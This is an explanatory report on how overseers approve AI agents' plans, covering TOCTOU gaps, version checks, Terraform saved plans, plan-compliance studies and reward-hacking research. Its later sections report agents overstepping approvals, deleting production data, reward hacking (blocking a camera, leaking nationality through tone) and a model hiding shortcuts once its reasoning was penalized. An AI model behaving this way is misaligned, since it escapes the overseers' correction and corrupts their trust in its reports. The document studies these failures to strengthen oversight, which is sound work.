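None of these methods can determine in advance every visible choice of a language model that writes public text, because each word is a choice. But the seL4 proof assumes that everything running on the kernel is malicious, and shows that the kernel still limits what information reaches each partition. The equivalent precaution for the complaints is to remove the phone numbers before the publishing agent receives the data. If the policy lets an agent both read a secret and publish, such a kernel doesn't limit what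 the agent passes on.

### Harm that the plan can't describe

The seL4 proof is also only as complete as its model of the machine. Murray and colleagues say the proof might still hold if someone moved the kernel to a processor with extra registers (small data stores) and forgot to clear them when switching partitions. The next partition could then read what the last one had left there, but the proof wouldn't reveal the leak because the model doesn't include those registers. The proof also covers little about timing, so one program might still learn about another from how long an operation takes.

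Ordinary compilers create a similar problem when they turn source code into machine code. D'Silva, Payer and Song, in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, describe a function that works as follows:

1. It reads a password into memory.
2. It computes a hash, a scrambled value that can stand in for the password.
3. It overwrites the password with zeros.
4. It returns the hash.

The program never reads the password's memory after overwriting it, so a compiler may remove the overwrite as useless to save time. Researchers have formally proved this optimisation correct, and the widely used compiler GCC applies it by default when optimisation is on. The function still returns the right hash, but the password stays in memory, where an attacker who exploits a bug elsewhere in the program might find it.

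Harm visibility fails here because the correctness proof covers the program's values but not the machine's memory. The concrete states "hash returned, password wiped" and "hash returned, password still in memory" therefore map to the same abstract state. D'Silva and colleagues recommend modelling the machine as well. Programmers can also mark memory that the compiler must leave alone, but they often use the marking incorrectly, and some compilers have mishandled it. Turning off all optimisation avoids the problem but, by one estimate, slows the program by a factor of five.

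An agent could make the same mistake with an ordinary script. Suppose a nightly script copies a customer table to a temporary file, calculates the day's sales, emails the totals and deletes the file. An engineer approves a plan to make the script faster without changing its output. The agent removes the deletion because no later step reads the file. The emailed totals are the same and all the tests pass, but a full copy of the customer data stays on the server.

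Whether that copy causes harm depends on what else can read it. Researchers in secure compilation study a similar question about code that runs alongside a compiled program. A browser may combine a verified encryption library with millions of lines of older code, and an attacker who exploits a bug in the older code may be able to read the library's private key. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) sets out a range of guarantees a compiler could give in this situation.

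A program robustly satisfies a property if the property holds whatever other code the program is combined with. Robust preservation means that if the original program satisfies a property against all code in its own language, the compiled program satisfies it against all machine-level code. Abate and colleagues prove that this holds for trace properties if and only if, whenever machine-level code can make the compiled program produce a trace, some code in the original language can make the original program produce the same trace. A developer who has considered every attack in the original language has then covered the machine-level attacks too.

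Restricting what the other code can do and stopping it from tampering with the program's internal data is enough to preserve safety properties. Preserving secrecy also requires stopping the other code from reading that data. Abate and colleagues prove that these requirements differ by constructing a compiler that robustly preserves every trace property but leaves private variables readable. It can do this because each trace property concerns a single run, and in any single run an attacker working in the original language could have guessed the secret. The leak is detectable only by comparing two runs with different secrets, since one fixed guess can't be right in both.

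In the sales example, the plan describes a script that reads a table and emails totals. Robust secrecy would mean that no other program on the server can get more than those totals from the script. Step coverage already requires the plan to allow for changes made by other programs, but that doesn't cover a program that reads a leftover file without changing anything. Abate and colleagues don't expect the compiler to provide all the protection, since the operating system and the hardware can help. The engineer could likewise run the script in a sandbox that deletes the script's temporary files when it ends, even if the agent left out the deletion step.

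### Damage in the middle of a step

A plan may also present several operations as a single step. In a hypothetical example, an agent has to update a shop's price list, a database table with 3,000 rows, and the engineer approves the step "replace the table with the new file". The agent deletes all the rows and starts to load the file one row at a time. Row 1,201 contains the word "twelve" where the database expects a number, so the load stops. The shop had no prices for a few seconds after the deletion, and now it has only 1,200.

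As in the cloud account example, which condition fails depends on what the plan tracks. If the empty table counts as "old prices" or "new prices", which are both safe states, harm visibility fails. If the empty table counts as a separate, bad state, step coverage fails, because the plan goes straight from old prices to new ones.

Finishing the load later doesn't repair the violation. Clarkson and Schneider, following earlier work by Alpern and Schneider, define the bad event in a safety property as one that no later event can undo. "The shop always has a full price list" is false once the table is empty. An engineer who cares only about the final result could choose a weaker rule, but would then need to be sure that the agent always finishes.

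An agent might update a shop's prices by deleting the old rows from a table and then loading new ones from a file. A crash, a lost connection, a full disk or a person pressing the stop button can keep it from finishing. The moment between two tool calls is usually the safest time to stop an agent, but stopping between these two would leave the shop without prices. Requiring approval for every call can make the gap longer, because the table stays empty while the agent waits for permission to load the file.

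Databases offer transactions for this purpose. A transaction groups operations so that either all take effect or none do, which is called atomicity. The agent opens a transaction, deletes the old rows, loads the new ones and then commits, which makes the changes permanent. If the load fails at row 1,201 or the connection drops, the database restores the 3,000 old rows. Other users normally don't see the empty table. The real table goes directly from old prices to new ones, as the plan says, although the new prices may still be wrong.

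Whether a transaction gives this protection can depend on details that a short plan leaves out. PostgreSQL can undo a command to drop a table inside a transaction, but MySQL commits automatically when it receives that command, so an interruption just afterwards leaves no table. The agent can avoid relying on an undo by loading the new prices into a second table, checking them, and then swapping the two tables' names in one operation.

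The seL4 researchers faced the same question of when several small steps may count as one. Some kernel operations, such as deleting a long chain of access rights, can pause partway through to let something else run. Murray and colleagues first split the kernel's operations into smaller steps, then merged everything a partition does between two timer ticks into one step. They could justify this because no other partition can observe anything until it next runs. By the same standard, "replace the table" is a single step only if nobody can read the table, change it or stop the agent partway through.

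Secrets can also leak in the middle of a step. D'Silva and colleagues describe a program that loads a secret only after checking that it has the right privileges. An optimising compiler may reorder this so that the program always loads the secret and erases it if the check fails. The final values are the same, but a run without the privileges now briefly holds the secret. Morgan argues that anyone who develops programs by refinement has to assume that an observer sees every intermediate value of a visible variable. Copying a secret into such a variable therefore reveals it, even if the next instruction overwrites the variable with zero. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes a leak between programs running at the same time that an older method misses because it leaves out the intermediate steps. An agent makes the same kind of mistake if it puts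 a password in a public code repository and removes it in the next update, because the repository's history keeps both versions.

Ordinary database transactions can't include emails or changes on other companies' servers. If an agent has to cancel an order and refund the customer through a payment company, an interruption after the cancellation leaves the customer with neither the goods nor the money. If the refund comes first, an interruption leaves the shop to send goods that nobody has paid for. The plan then has to show the state between the two steps, so that the overseer can choose the sequence that does less harm if interrupted.

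## What if the world changes between approval and execution?

Suppose the engineer with 40 cloud resources approves a list of the 12 duplicates for deletion at ten o'clock. At eleven, a colleague who needs a spare database connects the live website to one of them. At noon, the agent deletes all 12, and customers lose data, even though the list was correct when the engineer approved it and the agent followed it exactly.

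This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem, in which someone checks a condition, the condition changes, and an action that depends on it goes ahead anyway. The problem is an old one in operating systems, where a program may check that a user is allowed to open the file at a certain path, and an attacker may replace that file with a link to a protected one before the program opens it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) points out that agents leave similar gaps between tool calls. Plan approval adds a longer gap, because the last step may run hours after the overseer reviewed the plan.

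### Changed objects, changed names and false assumptions

In the example above, the object changed. The identifier on the list still referred to the same database, but the database had become part of production.

A name in the plan can also come to refer to different objects. Suppose the engineer approves "destroy the duplicates through Terraform" while Terraform's state file lists only the 12 duplicates. Before running the command, the agent unpacks an archive that replaces the state file with one listing all 40 resources, much as in the DataTalks.Club case. The resources and the plan's wording have not changed, but "the duplicates" now refers to 40 resources instead of 12, including 28 in production.

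Sometimes a background assumption is false from the start, as when Anthropic's cybersecurity tests assumed that the models had no internet access. This is a failure of start match, not strictly a TOCTOU problem, so checking for changes between approval and execution won't reveal it.

All of these changes happen in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories about approval flaws, since fixed, in the agents Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, something changed after the approval. For example, an OpenClaw user could approve the command `sh ./script.sh`, and the command would still run after somebody had rewritten the script. In another, the user approved a working folder, but the path to it was a link that later pointed elsewhere. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the product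 did. For instance, one product displayed a command without some of its arguments.

### How exposed are ordinary tasks?

Lilienthal and Hong built TOCTOU-Bench in August 2025 to find out how often everyday tasks contain such gaps. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle things like email, bank payments and travel bookings. Removing tasks about prompt injection and tasks that need only one tool call left 66. They labelled each by hand and found 56 in which an early tool call reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged. A badly timed change could mislead the agent in any of these 56 tasks, but the labels are not evidence that one did.

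They then tested three defences, using GPT-4o as the agent's main model.

- Prompt rewriting rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- State integrity monitoring stops the agent when it is about to complete a risky pair of tool calls. GPT-4o had picked out the risky pairs from the tools' descriptions. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences, but only 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned itself.
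- Tool fusing merges a risky pair into one operation, so the model doesn't stop to think in between. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed trajectories that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. The 12% is oddly low given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. Since 14% of 55 is also about eight, the figure may count only the vulnerabilities that the monitor detected. The drop is therefore weak evidence that agents became safer. Tool fusing has the clearest benefit, but it also removes the chance for a person or model to look at the result of the check.

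Browser agents have longer gaps because a model often needs 5 to 15 seconds to choose its next action, and the page can change during that time. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of such changes in March 2026. In some tests the interface changed, such as when a subscription box appeared where a link had been. In others the data changed, such as when a ticket price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had decided to buy at up to $600. In the rest, something expired, such as a one-time password.

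The researchers ran ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites, including eBay and Google Sheets. All ten failed every test involving changed data or expiry, and seven also failed every interface test. The three that passed the interface tests identify a button by its place in the page's code, so if the button disappears from the code, the click usually fails instead of landing on something else. Most of the others click on a screen position, where a different button can appear before the click.

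Their defence monitors the page while the model is thinking, and cancels the action and alerts the user if anything relevant changes. They tested it on one agent that had failed in all 14 cases. With the defence, the agent did not fail in any of ten runs of each case. A warning in its prompt made no measurable difference. The defence added less than 0.05 seconds per step, but left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click. Simulated attacks aimed at that gap succeeded in 5 of 2,000 attempts.

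False alarms may be the larger drawback. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and other harmless changes can stop the agent unnecessarily. They counted mistakes, not completed tasks, so their results don't show how much work the agent would still get done on a page that changes often.

### Identifiers and version checks

A fixed identifier always refers to the same thing. If the agent deletes 12 resources by identifier, it deletes those 12 whatever the state file lists. In Git, a commit identifier refers to one exact version of the code, while a branch name refers to the newest version on that branch. In one advisory that Santos-Grueiro examined, a Claude Code user could approve a plugin at a particular commit but get the newest version from a branch with the same name.

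A database can keep the same identifier while its contents or users change. A version check helps detect changed contents. The service gives each object a version number that goes up with every change, and accepts a write only if the number still matches the one the overseer saw. Web services can do this with the `If-Match` header, and Kubernetes, which manages software on groups of servers, has a `resourceVersion` field for it.

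*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows how an approved edit can overwrite newer work. In a single live run, one session of a coding agent queued a file edit for approval. Before it was approved, a second session got approval for its own edit to the file and saved it. When the first edit was approved, the agent's software checked the user, path, operation and permission but not the file's version, so the old edit overwrote the newer one. In 160 scripted conflicts, software without a version check overwrote the newer file every time. Software with the check blocked all 160 overwrites and still made the 140 edits whose approvals were current.

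The check and the write also have to be a single operation, or something can change between them. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared several checks on a PostgreSQL database, forcing changes into that gap at the worst moment. Some changes made the planned write unsafe, and others, such as an update to an audit field, were harmless.

| Check before the write | Unsafe writes, as a share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
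|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Safety conditions, checked in a separate step | 45.5% | 0% |
| Nothing in the test system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| The record's version is the same | 0% | 80% |
| The safety conditions still hold | 0% | 0% |

In this test, the separate check was no better than no check. But when changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of writes after a separate check were unsafe, so the check is a reasonable protection against accidents, though not against an attacker who can choose when to make the change. The 80% rate reflects the mix of changes in the test and could be very different in a real system.

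The version number has to come from the software's own record of what the agent read. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the number that the model put in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 44% of requests, the worst model in that test, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen.

Checking the safety conditions had the best results in the table, but it protects only against harms that somebody has listed. The researchers tried five other hazards, such as an expired approval, and the condition check missed all five. The version check caught three and missed the other two because the change was in a different table, for instance when a new job started to depend on a file that the agent was about to delete.

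The colleague who connects the website to a duplicate database creates the same difficulty. The change is in the website's settings, so the database's version number may stay the same. A rule against deleting a database that is in use would catch the change, but only if the service can detect that use and the colleague's change and the deletion share a lock. Zheng and colleagues ran 100 trials in which a new dependency appeared during the deletion. A check for dependencies missed it every time without a lock and caught it every time with one.

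### Approvals that expire

An approval can also expire. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviews 39 papers and finds a common weakness, which is that software checks a permission once and then trusts it indefinitely. One system in the review withdraws each permission as soon as the agent finishes the subtask that needed it.

Choosing when an approval should expire is difficult. Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed time limit can't replace a version check, because a short limit penalises careful reviewers and a long one leaves time for quick edits. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) instead estimate how long each approval will stay valid by dividing the distance to a safety limit by the recent rate of change. For example, if a sensor network may lose at most 10% of its data packets, and its current loss of 4%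 has been changing by about one percentage point per step, the approval lasts six steps.

In five simulated systems, between 3.4% and 24.7% of initially correct approvals had become wrong eight steps later. With the estimate, the range was 0% to 1.8%. These figures cover only the approvals that each method let through, so a method could improve its score by refusing more often. The estimate assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past, so a sudden jump can make it wrong.

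People may also withdraw an approval while the agent is working. A version check won't detect this, because the resource itself hasn't changed. Santos-Grueiro told five models that they could make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held, then withdrew the approval or altered a condition partway through. When the models weren't notified, GPT-5.6 Sol made the unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When they were notified, the numbers fell to one and zero, though two weaker models went ahead more often.

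In Santos-Grueiro's remedy, the approval service issues a permission that covers one exact action, works once and soon expires. The service that carries out the action uses up the permission in the same operation. This doesn't depend on the model noticing that something has changed. If the two services are separate, the permission can still work after approval is withdrawn, but only until it expires.

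### What does a saved Terraform plan guarantee?

Terraform's saved plans combine several of these protections. The command `terraform plan -out` saves a list of changes to a file, along with the configuration, input values and starting state. A reviewer can print the list before anyone applies it. According to *Create a Terraform plan*, a tutorial from Terraform's developer, HashiCorp, applying the file makes only the listed changes. HashiCorp describes this as a guarantee that the changes match what the team approved, even if they are applied later or on another machine. The list can still have gaps because some values, such as a new server's identifier, appear only as "known after apply".

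The guarantee depends on using the saved plan file. If someone reads the output of `terraform plan` and then runs `terraform apply` without the file, Terraform makes a new plan, which may be different, and normally prompts for approval. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform skips the prompt when given a saved plan because it treats passing the file as approval, even for deletions. Terraform doesn't accept planning options with a saved plan, so an agent can't turn that plan into one that destroys everything, but it could still create a different plan file and apply that.

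Terraform refuses to apply a saved plan if the state has changed since the plan was made. Each version of the state has a serial number, which goes up with every new version, and a lineage, an identifier shared by all versions in a series. Both must match the saved plan exactly, according to an answer on HashiCorp's forum in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. If the serial differs, Terraform reports that the plan is stale, and if the lineage differs, it reports that the plan doesn't match the state.

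This would have helped in the example with the replaced state file. If the engineer had approved a saved plan to destroy the 12 duplicates, Terraform would have refused to apply it after the swap, because an older file from the same series would have had a different serial and a file from another series would have had a different lineage. If the agent had made the plan after the swap, the plan would have listed 40 deletions instead of 12, and the engineer would have had to notice the difference.

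Terraform's test compares two records without checking either against the cloud account. It can therefore reject a plan when nothing important has changed, such as after someone edits only the state, according to another forum answer in *Showing what has changed on stale plan*. It can also miss a real change. If a colleague reconnects the website without using Terraform, the state stays the same, so Terraform still treats the plan as valid.

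A saved plan may also become unusable after a failed attempt to apply it. In *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user whose plan failed partway found that Terraform treated it as stale, so finishing would require a new plan. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, discards a saved plan if the state changes before anyone confirms it. It may also discard plans that nobody confirms within a few weeks, according to the company's *modes and options*.

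### Mistakes that were there at approval

Suppose the list of 12 identifiers includes `orders-2`, a production database, instead of one of the duplicates, and the engineer approves the list without noticing. When Terraform applies the saved plan, the identifier still refers to the same database, the version number hasn't changed, and the approval is only minutes old. Terraform follows the plan exactly as approved and deletes the database.

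Fixed identifiers, version checks and saved plans protect a decision from later changes, even if the decision was wrong. Catching this mistake requires testing the fact itself. The cloud account could block the deletion of any resource with a production label, which would save `orders-2` if somebody had labelled it correctly. Similarly, a tester checking whether a machine is cut off from the internet has to try to connect from it, because rereading a wrong description an hour later won't reveal the error.

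## How closely do agents follow the plans they are given?

Terraform makes exactly the changes listed in a saved plan, but an agent that reads an approved plan as text can skip steps, reorder them or add its own. Two studies published in 2026 found that agents often depart from their plans. Neither measured how often these departures caused damage.

### Following a standard plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 traces of agents trying to fix bugs in real software. The agents ran on SWE-agent, which lets a language model read, edit and test code, and used one of four models, all weaker than today's best. SWE-agent's standard instructions include a plan with four phases:

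1. Navigation: find and read the relevant files.
2. Reproduction: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the code to fix the bug.
4. Validation: run that test again and write others to check the fix.

The researchers compared eight settings: this plan, the same plan with a reminder every five steps, no plan, and five altered plans. Each altered plan removed reproduction, removed validation, added runs of the project's existing tests, added a closing summary, or put the patch before reproduction.

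A program labelled each action with its phase, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those that two of the researchers gave to a sample of 320 actions. From the labels, the researchers calculated three scores between 0 and 1:

- Coverage is the share of the planned phases that occur at least once.
- Order is the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
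- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the trace combined. It falls when the agent adds other kinds of work.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of coverage, order and fidelity. An agent that reads the code, patches it and stops scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives about 0.63 overall. An agent that goes through all four phases but writes its test before reading any code scores about 0.91 overall.

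The table shows average scores with reminders, for the bugs that each model managed to fix.

| Model | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Devstral-small did nearly everything in the plan but added other work, mostly runs of existing tests. The DeepSeek models added little but skipped phases. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

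DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan less closely without reminders, while the other three models scored about the same either way. All four fixed more bugs with reminders. One likely reason is that the plan has less influence as file contents and error messages accumulate after it. An approved plan would have the same problem on a long task, and repeating it takes little effort.

Some of the apparent compliance was the agents' default behavior. Devstral-small still went through the four phases in most runs when it had no plan. When the plan called for patching the bug before reproducing it, the model often reproduced it first. Compliance was 13% lower on average on 31 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that the models are less likely to have seen in training. So an overseer should expect an agent to follow a plan less closely where the plan differs from the usual way of doing the task, such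 as by including an unusual precaution.

Taking the plan away lowered every model's success rate, but removing just one phase often lowered it further. Part of that further drop came from formatting errors and had little to do with strategy. Without the reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls in the wrong format on 349 of the 497 bugs in the main test set, and many of those runs ended early.

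Following a good plan could also backfire. Each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs without a plan that it failed to fix with one. Chance explains many of these, but between 4 and 16 per model remained after the researchers allowed for it. In these cases, the standard plan had led the model to write a test first, the test was wrong, and the model kept changing its code to pass it.

These scores describe how an agent approaches a task, but they are a poor measure of safety. Under the three-step plan for the cloud account, an agent that lists the resources, destroys all 40 and then checks the website gets a perfect 1. An agent that makes a backup before deleting the right 12 gets 0.91, because the plan didn't include a backup.

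### Following a plan the agent wrote

In a plan mode, the agent usually writes the plan itself. In September 2026, Oota, Herrera and colleagues studied this case in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* They had three models write a plan for each task and then work through the task one action at a time, with the plan available as text. The tasks came from four test sets covering simulated housework, two kinds of web browsing, and software repair.

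A program then scored each run. It dropped any step of the plan that didn't describe an action, and passed the run only if every remaining step matched something the agent did, in the declared order. Extra actions in between made no difference. In one run, the plan was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine. The agent went to two countertops before it found the mug, and the run passed.

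On housework, software repair and one of the web sets, between 12% and 45% of runs passed, depending on the model. The paper's summary gives the range as 22–45%, which leaves out the lowest result in its table. More runs passed on the other web set, WebArena, but the paper gives conflicting figures for it. Runs with longer plans passed much less often. In the housework tasks, 37–50% of runs passed when the plan had four or five steps, 5–21% when it had six or seven, and almost none when it was longer.

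The pass rates are rough. Two people who judged 100 of the housework runs agreed on only 71 of them. Their kappa was 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them about equally well. The rule is also strict, since one missing step fails the whole run.

For an overseer, though, the rule is poorly suited because it penalizes skipped steps but not extra actions, which an overseer has most reason to fear. If the cleanup agent skips the final check of the website, the run fails, although nothing is lost. If it lists the resources, deletes the 12 duplicates, also deletes `orders-2` and then checks the website, the run passes. The fidelity score of Liu and colleagues wouldn't catch the extra deletion either, because it counts kinds of activity and the plan already includes deleting. Skipped steps matter to safety mainly when the step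 was a safeguard, such as a backup.

Oota and colleagues also tested software that keeps control of the plan and gives the model one part at a time. With DeepSeek-V4, success on the housework tasks rose from 48% to 84% when the software worked through a plan divided into subgoals. It reached 92% when the software tried several plans, each from a fresh start, and kept the best result. This last method requires resetting the environment between plans, which is easy in a simulated kitchen but not in a production database.

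*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between not following the plan and carrying out a planned step badly. It sorts 281 errors that experts found in 59 traces of agents doing online research into categories, and one error could belong to several.

| What the error concerned | Errors | High-impact errors |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the plan | 14 | 3 |
| Departure from the plan | 65 | 52 |
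| How the agent made a tool call | 128 | 53 |

"Impact" here means the effect on the task, and a research agent has few ways to damage anything. Still, a reviewer who spotted every flaw in these plans would have caught only 14 of the 281 errors. Tool-call errors, such as wrong parameters, can occur even when the agent follows its plan exactly. An error of this kind, a wrong address, emptied the Prisma database.

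### When is a deviation tolerable?

Step coverage already allows extra steps that don't change anything the plan describes. Research on robot motion offers a way to work out how much an overseer can tolerate deviations that do.

A robot often has to plan its path with a simplified model of itself, because a realistic one takes too long to compute. A drone, for example, can't turn as sharply as a point on a map, and wind pushes it off course. In *FaSTrack*, Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017) calculate in advance how far the drone can stray from the planned path. They treat the problem as a chase in which the motion of the planned point and the wind widen the gap and the drone steers to narrow it. For each relative starting state r (the drone's speed, its tilt, and its position relative to the planned point), they compute V(r), the largest gap that could ever open up if the drone steers as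 well as possible.

The smallest value of V is the tracking error bound. During the flight, the system uses it as follows:

1. Detect nearby obstacles and enlarge each one by the bound.
2. Plan a path around the enlarged obstacles with the simple model.
3. Fly the drone with any controller while it is well within the bound, and switch to a precomputed safety controller when it reaches the edge.

In the simulation, the planned point moved at up to 0.5 metres per second in each direction, and wind added at most 0.1 metres per second. The bound was 0.81 metres in each direction. If the drone has to pass between two walls 2 metres apart, enlarging each wall by this bound leaves a corridor of 2 − 2 × 0.81 = 0.38 metres for the planned path, ignoring the drone's own width. If the walls are 1.5 metres apart, no corridor remains and the planner has to find another route, even though the drone might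 well have got through.

The drone gives up that route in exchange for a guarantee that holds for any path and any length of flight, as long as the wind stays within its limit and the drone detects obstacles early enough. *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021), a fuller version of the work, contrasts this with the common practice of choosing a safety margin by rule of thumb, which guarantees nothing. It also covers vehicles that can't keep up with the planned point, for which the bound grows over time by a known amount.

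Few agent tasks have a useful measure of how far an action is from the plan. A drone that is 10 centimetres off course is nearly where it should be, but no margin of error around "delete these 12 resources" makes a near miss safe. The command that wiped a Mac user's home directory differed from a harmless one only by the `~/` at the end, and `orders-2` looks much like the name of a duplicate.

Money is an exception. Suppose an agent may spend at most $1,000 on cloud services, no purchase can cost more than $50, and software stops all purchases once the total reaches $950. This $50 margin keeps the total under $1,000 whatever the agent chooses to buy, because the last purchase must start from a total below $950.

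### From a rate per step to a risk per task

Without a bound on how far an agent can deviate from its plan, an overseer can at best know how often it deviates. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of a harmful deviation. The chance of at least one harmful deviation is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%, over 50 steps and passes 50% after 69 steps. Keeping the risk of a 50-step task below 1% would require a rate of no more than about one in 5,000 steps. The drone's bound doesn't grow in this way because the drone corrects its position throughout the flight, but an agent can't correct the deletion of a database just by continuing its task.

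The 1% is an illustration, since no study described here measured the rate of harmful deviations. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. As with the five-step plan and its 100,000 refinements, the share of runs with at least one error depends on how often errors occur in the same runs, and here it could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. A rate is even less informative about an agent that knowingly oversteps its limits, because that agent's deviations depend on what it stands to gain.

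Results from Oota and colleagues suggest that assuming an agent misses steps at a constant rate can be too optimistic for long plans. With the model Gemma-4-26B, about 50% of housework runs passed when the plan had four or five steps. If the agent had missed steps independently at a constant rate, about 36% would have passed with six or seven steps, but only 5% did. Length alone may not explain the difference, because longer plans often go with harder tasks and each run was limited to 24 actions. Still, a good record on short tasks is a poor basis for predicting performance on long ones.

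### Can training keep agents to a plan?

Liu and colleagues suggest using plan compliance as one training signal but advise against maximising it, because agents sometimes do better by adapting. An overseer also has to worry that training might teach an agent to satisfy the approver without becoming safer.

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, called the reward. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Some hacks take several steps that each look harmless. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that removes the incentive for these multi-step hacks.

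At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + rₙ, the reward for this step plus all later rewards, which it may discount. MONA favours the action that maximises rᵢ + aᵢ, where aᵢ is the overseer's approval. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be later, without waiting to see what happens. An early action that sets up a trick therefore gets no credit for the reward the trick later produces. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

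The researchers compared the two methods in three small experiments:

- An agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Ordinary training led to tests so simple that bad code passed, so the reward was high while the code did badly on better tests that the agent never saw. With MONA, the reward was lower and the code was better.
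- An agent rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer. A monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the agent passed the information on through its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality had no effect on its decisions.
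- In a simple grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw the box go in. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera with one box and scored twice. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended.

None of these experiments tested whether an agent keeps to an approved plan, and the first two had only two steps each. MONA can reduce performance, because the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

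MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, which is its most important limit for plan approval. An agent can still gain by making one action look better to the overseer than it is, and writing a plan is one action. If approval of the plan is the reward, training favours plans that people approve, whether or not they are safe to carry out. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. "Delete the duplicates" is too big a step by that standard, but a command that deletes one resource may be small enough if the engineer can look up the resource's identifier.

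In the loan application test, the researchers also tried basing approval on outcomes. They replaced the overseer's judgement with the result that a fixed copy of the model got from the rewritten text, and the agent went back to conveying nationality through its tone.

### Rewarding text that looks safe

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

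Open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61% during the run, measured by how often related terms appeared. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so penalizing the reasoning probably caused it to mention them less.

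The loan experiment is similar but provides weaker evidence. In one run, the researchers mistakenly reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the agent still conveyed nationality through its tone without naming it. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

It is unclear how far the Google result applies to plans. It comes from one small run that wasn't part of any production model, and it concerns reasoning, which a model writes while working on a task. An approved plan is also an instruction that the agent reads later. Agents follow plans to some extent, so rewarding safer plans might make their actions somewhat safer too.

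But the same pressure could arise if an agent is rewarded for finishing quickly and penalized for plans that mention dangerous commands. It would get the most reward by using the commands and leaving them out of the plan. In the cloud account, "run `terraform destroy`" would score badly and "remove the duplicates" would score well, though the agent might run the same command in both cases. The engineer would then not see the one phrase that might have prompted a question. Scoring the commands themselves before they run, with the identifiers visible, would reduce the agent's incentive to write a vague plan.

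## How well do people and models judge from a plan or a summary?

Listing a dangerous command such as `terraform destroy` in a plan improves safety only if the reviewer reacts to it. In experiments, people often accepted flawed plans, wrong results and plainly dangerous commands, and many felt confident when they did. AI models catch more dangerous commands than people do, but their judgments often change when part of the record is missing.

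### Trust in flawed plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited online used an assistant built on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's. The assistant wrote step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and setting alarms, and carried them out in a simulation. Three plans were correct and three had flaws. About half of the participants could edit the plans. Separately, about half could check and correct each action as the assistant worked.

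Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. The researchers counted this judgement as correct if the person trusted a plan that deserved the top quality score or distrusted any other plan. People were right about half the time, whether or not they could edit the plans. Someone who trusted all six original plans would have done as well. Depending on the task and group, 75% to 97% of judgements were right when the original plan was correct, but only 3% to 27% were right when it was flawed.

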